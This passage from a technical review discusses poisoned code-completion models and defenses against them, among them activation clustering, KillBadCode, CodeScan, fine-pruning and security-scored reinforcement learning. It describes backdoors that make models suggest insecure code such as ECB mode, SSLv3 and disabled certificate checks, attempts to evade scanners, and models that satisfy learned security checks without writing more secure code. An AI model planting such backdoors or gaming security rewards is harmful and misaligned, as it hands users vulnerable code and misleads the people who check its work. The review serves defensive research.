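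They did test two defenses from image recognition. Both start with a model trained on the poisoned data and record its activations, the numbers inside the network, as it reads each training file. Activation clustering sorts the files into two groups with similar activations and treats one group as poisoned. The spectral signature method finds the direction in which the activations vary most and flags the files that lie far along it. Both need some known poison for calibration, and the team generously gave them the attacker's own files. These are the results for attacks aimed at everyone:

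| Model and payload | Clustering: clean files flagged | Clustering: poison caught | Spectral: clean files flagged | Spectral: poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB mode | 81.0% | 86.0% | 83.2% | 80.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 45.0% | 75.0% | 48.8% | 43.0% |
| Pythia, ECB mode | 87.5% | 100.0% | 54.8% | 39.0% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 33.6% | 100.0% | 20.5% | 98.0% |

In the first three rows, the spectral method flagged clean files more often than poisoned ones, so choosing files at random would have worked better. This happened in six of the team's eight trials, which include the targeted attacks. The method did best against a targeted SSLv3 attack on Pythia, where it flagged all the poisoned files and 17.8% of the clean ones. At that rate, filtering a set like the one Aghakhani and colleagues used, with 160 poisoned files among 80,000, would discard about 14,000 clean files to remove the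 160 poisoned ones.

### Looking for unnatural code

*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes KillBadCode, a filter that doesn't need a poisoned model. It relies on programmers writing code repetitive enough that even a crude statistical model can predict it fairly well. Inserting a trigger should make the code harder to predict.

KillBadCode trains a small model on clean code (2,000 snippets were enough) to predict each token from the three before it. The model's average surprise at a snippet c with tokens t₁, …, tₙ is

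H(c) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | tᵢ₋₃, tᵢ₋₂, tᵢ₋₁).

The filter then deletes one token at a time from each snippet in the untrusted dataset and recalculates H. If H falls, the token didn't fit its surroundings. KillBadCode sums these reductions for each token over the whole dataset, treats the ten tokens with the largest totals as triggers and discards every sample that contains one. It uses totals because the largest reduction in a single snippet may not come from the trigger. In one example, deleting the harmless word "hex" lowered H more than deleting the trigger "rb", but the trigger stood out clearly over all the snippets.

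Larger models did worse, wrongly flagging more clean samples. In one trial, CodeBERT flagged 65% of them and CodeLlama, a code model from Meta, flagged 93%, compared with 3.8% for the small model. Sun and colleagues think this is because larger models use so much context that one odd token barely affects their predictions.

The KillBadCode paper reports trials of five poisoning methods on each of four tasks: finding defects, finding duplicated code, searching for code and repairing code. In each trial, 1% of the training samples were poisoned. KillBadCode caught every poisoned sample in all 20 trials. The paper gives an average false alarm rate of 8.30%, but the 20 rates in its results table average about 6.8% and range from under 2% to 23.4%.

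With 1% poison, a false alarm rate of 8.3% means that only about one discarded sample in nine is poisoned. In 10,000 samples, the filter would remove the 100 poisoned ones and about 820 clean ones. The paper reports average precision of about 90% or more on each task, roughly what the filter would achieve if half the samples were poisoned. On defect detection, the filter cut the attack's success rate from 99.24% to 33.53%, close to the 30.82% of a model trained on clean data. Losing the clean samples did little harm to accuracy on ordinary inputs, which was 61.65% with the filter and 61.90% without it.

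The filter's performance also depends on how the tokenizer splits code. On defect detection, switching from CodeLlama's tokenizer to CodeBERT's lowered the average share of poisoned samples caught from 100% to 8.37%.

A bigger problem is that none of the payloads in these trials was insecure code that still does its job. The payloads were wrong labels, altered search rankings and, for code repair, a fixed program that shuts down the computer's process. The triggers were odd tokens added to names, renamed variables and blocks of code that never run. The trials therefore don't show that KillBadCode would catch a file that simply uses ECB mode.

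Sun and colleagues tried triggers chosen to fit their surroundings better, and the filter still caught 94.9% and 96.5% of the poison on average. They also considered the ordinary word "get" as a trigger. The code still looked natural, but the attack was weak because 61.48% of the Python snippets already contained the word, and their correct answers varied widely. They concluded that natural triggers work poorly.

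That conclusion doesn't carry over to the attacks on code completion, where the trigger is the start of a line that selects an encryption mode. This trigger is both natural and rare, and the data-poisoned GPT-2 suggested ECB every time. A file that uses ECB looks like many real files, so deleting the word might not make the file easier to predict. If the 2,000 clean snippets contained no encryption, the filter might treat all encryption code as odd and discard the secure examples along with the insecure ones. Nobody has tested either case. Sun and colleagues also say their method is not suitable for triggers in comments and other text outside the code, where COVERT and TROJANPUZZLE put their poison.

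### Scanning a finished model

Many companies use models that others trained, so they have no training data to filter. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, which needs only the model's output. The paper's lead author, Shenao Yan, also led the study that introduced the CodeBreaker attack.

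CodeScan relies on the fact that a poisoned model tends to complete its payload once it has written the first token, even without the trigger. The scanner therefore only has to find that first token, not the trigger, and it can try every token in a vocabulary.

The user of CodeScan names a type of flaw and supplies 20 harmless prompts in which it could occur. In the trials, these were real files cut off just before the security-sensitive line. CodeScan appends one candidate token to all 20 prompts and collects the continuations. It then replaces variable names, constants and arguments with placeholders and compares the continuations line by line, so programs with the same structure match even if they open different files.

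If one structure appears in more than five continuations and at least twice as often as the next most common, CodeScan keeps it. Otherwise it calculates the entropy, a measure of how evenly the continuations are spread over K structures:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share with structure k. It drops the token if H is above 85% of its maximum, log₂ K. Groups of 10, 9 and 1, for example, give about 78%, so CodeScan keeps the two largest. It drops 20 continuations with 20 different structures. At the end, a language model (GPT-5 mini) judges whether any structure that remains contains the named flaw. If one does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned and shows the code it found.

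The structural comparison is needed because clean code is repetitive too. Given the word "month", a clean model will list the twelve months regardless of the prompt. BAIT, an earlier scanner that looks for repeated tokens in ordinary language models, falsely flagged 70.37% of clean code models.

The team fine-tuned 84 poisoned and 27 clean seven-billion-parameter models based on CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2. They used the plain attack, COVERT, TROJANPUZZLE and CodeBreaker, with and without an added trigger, and poison made up 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data. One of the three flaws, listening on all network interfaces, lets a program accept connections from other computers when it should accept them only from its own.

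| Flaw | Poisoned models flagged | Correct payload recovered | False alarm rate on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template that doesn't neutralize HTML | 30 of 30 | 28 | 0% |
| Disabled certificate check | 30 of 30 | 30 | 11.1% |
| Listening on all network interfaces | 24 of 24 | 23 | 11.1% |

CodeScan flagged every poisoned model, and the paper's precision figures imply that it recovered the right code in 81 of 84 cases. It also detected the poison in six larger models with up to 34 billion parameters. The average false alarm rate was 7.41%, equivalent to 2 in 27, so a different set of clean models could easily have given a rate a few times higher or lower. Scans of poisoned models, which can stop as soon as they find the payload, took 58 minutes on average.

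A simpler method, which gives the language model all 20 continuations for each token and skips the structural comparison, also flagged every poisoned model. Its false alarm rate was 11.11%, and it took about three times as long on the poisoned models. This suggests that detection depends mostly on trying every token and having a good judge, and that the structural comparison mainly saves time. But when the simpler method ran out of time, the team helped it by supplying the payload's true first token.

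Language models used as judges have quickly become better at detecting disguised vulnerabilities. CodeBreaker used GPT-4 to disguise vulnerable code so that GPT-4 itself would miss it. When asked about the specific flaw in samples prepared this way, GPT-4 recognized it 22.67% of the time and GPT-5 mini 98%. However, all 300 samples were vulnerable, so a judge that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%.

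Yan and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could evade CodeScan by using less poison. They tried nine amounts, from about 0.2% to 5% of the fine-tuning data, and the attack never both worked well and went undetected. When they planted three differently structured payloads for the same flaw in one model, CodeScan detected two and missed the third. The model gave the missed payload as its first answer on only one prompt in 20, so spreading the poison over several forms also weakened the attack.

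CodeScan depends on the user naming the right flaw. A company could scan for a longer list, such as the 31 weakness types in CWEval, but a scan that finds nothing has to go through the whole vocabulary. At the six hours per scan that the team allowed, the list could take almost eight days. With a false alarm rate of 7.41% per type, a clean model would also produce about two false alarms on average. The payload must recur in much the same form, too. Path traversal and unsafe loading, two other flaws the team tried, meet this condition when the payload is a particular function call. If an agent leaves out a different access check in every project, CodeScan might find no common structure.

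A positive result also doesn't show that an attacker poisoned the model. CodeScan looks for a recurring insecure pattern, and some clean models have such patterns, like the unsafe loading in the newest DeepSeek models. The CodeScan team avoided this problem by choosing prompts on which a clean model writes secure code, but a user who scans someone else's model may not have a clean copy for choosing such prompts.

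A scanner that reads only output has an advantage for models trained with reinforcement learning, since it doesn't matter how the flaw got into the model. But all the models in these trials learned their payloads from fine-tuning examples. A model that learned an insecure habit from test scores might finish the same payload less reliably after its first token, which the trials didn't test.

### Repairing a poisoned model

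Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without knowing what it is. The developer runs clean examples through the model and switches off the neurons that hardly respond, on the theory that the backdoor uses neurons that ordinary inputs don't. Further training on clean examples then repairs the damage. Schuster and colleagues switched off 80% of the neurons in the last layer, with these results on models trained on poisoned data:

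| Model and payload | Payload as top suggestion, before | After | Top-five accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB mode, everyone | 100.0% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 90.5% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3, everyone | 90.5% | 0.1% | 92.6% | 90.3% |
| Pythia, SSLv3, everyone | 39.5% | 7.3% | 88.6% | 81.6% |
| Pythia, SSLv3, inside one repository | 96.7% | 33.3% | 88.7% | 81.6% |

The team calls the existing defenses "largely ineffective", which seems too harsh for fine-pruning on GPT-2. Fine-pruning almost completely stopped the model from making the payload its top suggestion, and it lowered accuracy by about two points. The team objects that two points is a lot for a completion tool, and more than the accuracy lost to the attack itself. A company that knew its model was poisoned might still accept the loss, but one that only suspected poisoning would lose the accuracy even if the model was clean.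 On Pythia, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by about seven points and only partly removed the backdoor.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested fine-pruning on their path traversal attack with the smaller CodeGen model. They pruned 4% of the neurons in certain layers and then trained for ten epochs on 10,000 clean Python files. The success rate with ten attempts fell from 80% to 55% for the plain attack, from 77.5% to 52.5% for COVERT and from 55% to 25% for TROJANPUZZLE. The unpoisoned model had written this payload on 12.5% of the test files, so all three attacks still succeeded at least twice as often as that. The average share of HumanEval problems solved within fifty attempts fell by 1.25 points to 13.21%. Pruning 8% gave similar results.

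Much of the improvement may come from the extra training. When the same team continued training on the poisoned data, the three rates fell by 27.5 to 35 points between the second and tenth epochs, about as much as with fine-pruning. Fine-pruning used far fewer files, though, and the experiments didn't separate the effect of pruning from that of the clean training.

The method also needs files that are known to be clean, and a company that had such a collection might not have used the poisoned files at all. To test how clean the files had to be, the team added ten poison files to the 10,000 clean ones. After three epochs, none of the attacks had weakened, whereas the fully clean set had lowered their success rates by 5 to 17.5 points. After ten epochs, the plain attack succeeded on 65% of the files and COVERT on 67.5%, compared with 55% and 52.5% for the clean set.

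Neither team tried fine-pruning on a model with more than 350 million parameters. Aghakhani and colleagues also left out running a static analyzer on the code a model writes, a defense that many companies already have. They reasoned that an attacker could use the same methods to plant code that isn't insecure, such as code that favors one company's cloud library. That is a fair point about poisoning in general, but it doesn't make the analyzer less useful against insecure code.

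### Scoring security in the reward

Developers who use reinforcement learning can try to teach a model secure coding directly by adding a security score to the functional score. A static analyzer is the scorer that takes the least compute. The pilot study *SecureCodeRL* trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters using Bandit, a static analyzer for Python, and shows how a model can learn nothing from such a reward.

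In the final evaluation on 20 programming-contest problems, every program got full marks for security, although only 45% of the programs from the model before reinforcement learning were valid Python. The security score contributed 0.40 to the average reward, which was 0.40 or 0.41 for every version of the model. The paper doesn't report the security scores during training. But in an earlier benchmark on similar problems, Bandit found no security issues in 96.3% to 99.7% of the programs from three other models, so the model probably learned little from Bandit's scores. Contest problems rarely involve passwords, databases or web pages.

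The paper gives no secure-and-correct rate. Only one program, from one of the four versions, passed any test, so the rate can't have been above 5%. With so few working programs, a perfect security score doesn't indicate whether the model writes secure code.

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* presents SecCoderX, which replaces the analyzer with a model trained to recognize vulnerable code. This model can detect flaws that don't match a fixed rule. But it scores a program from its text, and training may teach the coding model to write insecure programs that it rates as secure.

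Le and colleagues built FALCON to reduce that risk. A language model writes short scripts, called probes, that attack the program, and FALCON runs them and records what happens. For a file server, a probe might request a file from outside the public folder. The probes contain no expected results. A separate verifier reads the record and decides whether the program did something insecure, which is easier than deciding whether it could ever do so. GPT-5.2 was correct 87.99% of the time when it judged these records and 61.16% of the time when it judged source code.

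A probe can itself cause damage that is then wrongly attributed to the program under test. FALCON therefore checks that the program caused the recorded event. In trials with coding agents, it rejected 11.39% of the probes because they failed this check.

When used as a reward, FALCON removes a program's security score only if a probe crashes the program with a memory error or triggers one of 21 fixed detectors. All other programs get full marks for security, including those that no probe managed to test. Le and colleagues chose this rule because false alarms would repeatedly penalize correct code and push the model toward overcautious programs that don't work. However, flaws the probes miss go unpenalized. Programs too broken to attack also get full marks for security, so the functional score has to penalize them.

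Before training anything, the team compared four security signals by having GPT-5.4 mini repair its CWEval programs over five rounds. They measured the real improvement with CWEval's own tests, which the model never saw.

| Signal | Rise in programs the signal judged secure | Change in secure-and-correct rate on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| Static analyzer (CodeQL) | 5.0 points | +6.7 points |
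| Language model reading the code | 16.0 points | 0 |
| Security tests written by a language model | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

With FALCON, the rate rose from 61.34% to 86.55%. The other two signals based on language models showed progress that the hidden tests didn't confirm. This shows that a model can learn to satisfy a security check without writing more secure code, though it isn't evidence about training because the model's weights stayed fixed. This result is also the main reason to doubt a learned reward that nobody has checked against separate tests.

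They then used GRPO to train versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with three and seven billion parameters. The security reward came from either a static analyzer, a learned scorer, FALCON or a pair of these. All the models improved on the reward they trained on. At both sizes, FALCON gave a higher secure-and-correct rate on held-out tests than the static analyzer or the learned scorer, and combining FALCON with either one raised the rate further. The models' secure-and-correct rates ranged from 29% to 77%.

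Le and colleagues used the same models and tests for every reward, so their comparison is more useful than one between separate papers, although they were also testing their own method. *SecureCodeRL* used contest problems and a much smaller model, so its ceiling of 5% reflects the model more than the use of static analyzers as rewards.

The gains were smaller on larger tasks. With FALCON inside coding agents that edit whole projects, the share of tasks that met the security criteria rose by 3 to 5 percentage points for each of four models. The highest share was 25.27%.

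### What a security score could do against a poisoned test

None of the reward trials included an attacker, but the GRPO arithmetic gives some idea of what would happen with a test that only insecure code passes, such as the certificate test of Roesner and Kohno. Suppose the reward is w for passing the functional tests plus 1 − w for being secure, and the security scorer detects the flaw. Insecure programs in a group then earn w and secure ones earn 1 − w.

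If w is above one half, as in *SecureCodeRL*, training still favors the insecure programs. If w is exactly one half, all the programs earn the same reward and the poisoned task has no effect. If w is below one half, training favors the secure programs, even though they all fail the functional tests.

A developer could instead multiply the two scores, so that a program earns a reward only if it works and is secure. In a group where only insecure programs pass the tests, every program would then earn zero and the model would not be updated. On unpoisoned tasks, secure programs that work would still earn the full reward. This would neutralize a poisoned test without the developer having to find it, but only for flaws that the scorer detects. FALCON's rule counts a program as secure if no detector covers its flaw, so the poisoned test would push the model toward such programs as strongly as if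 there were no security score.
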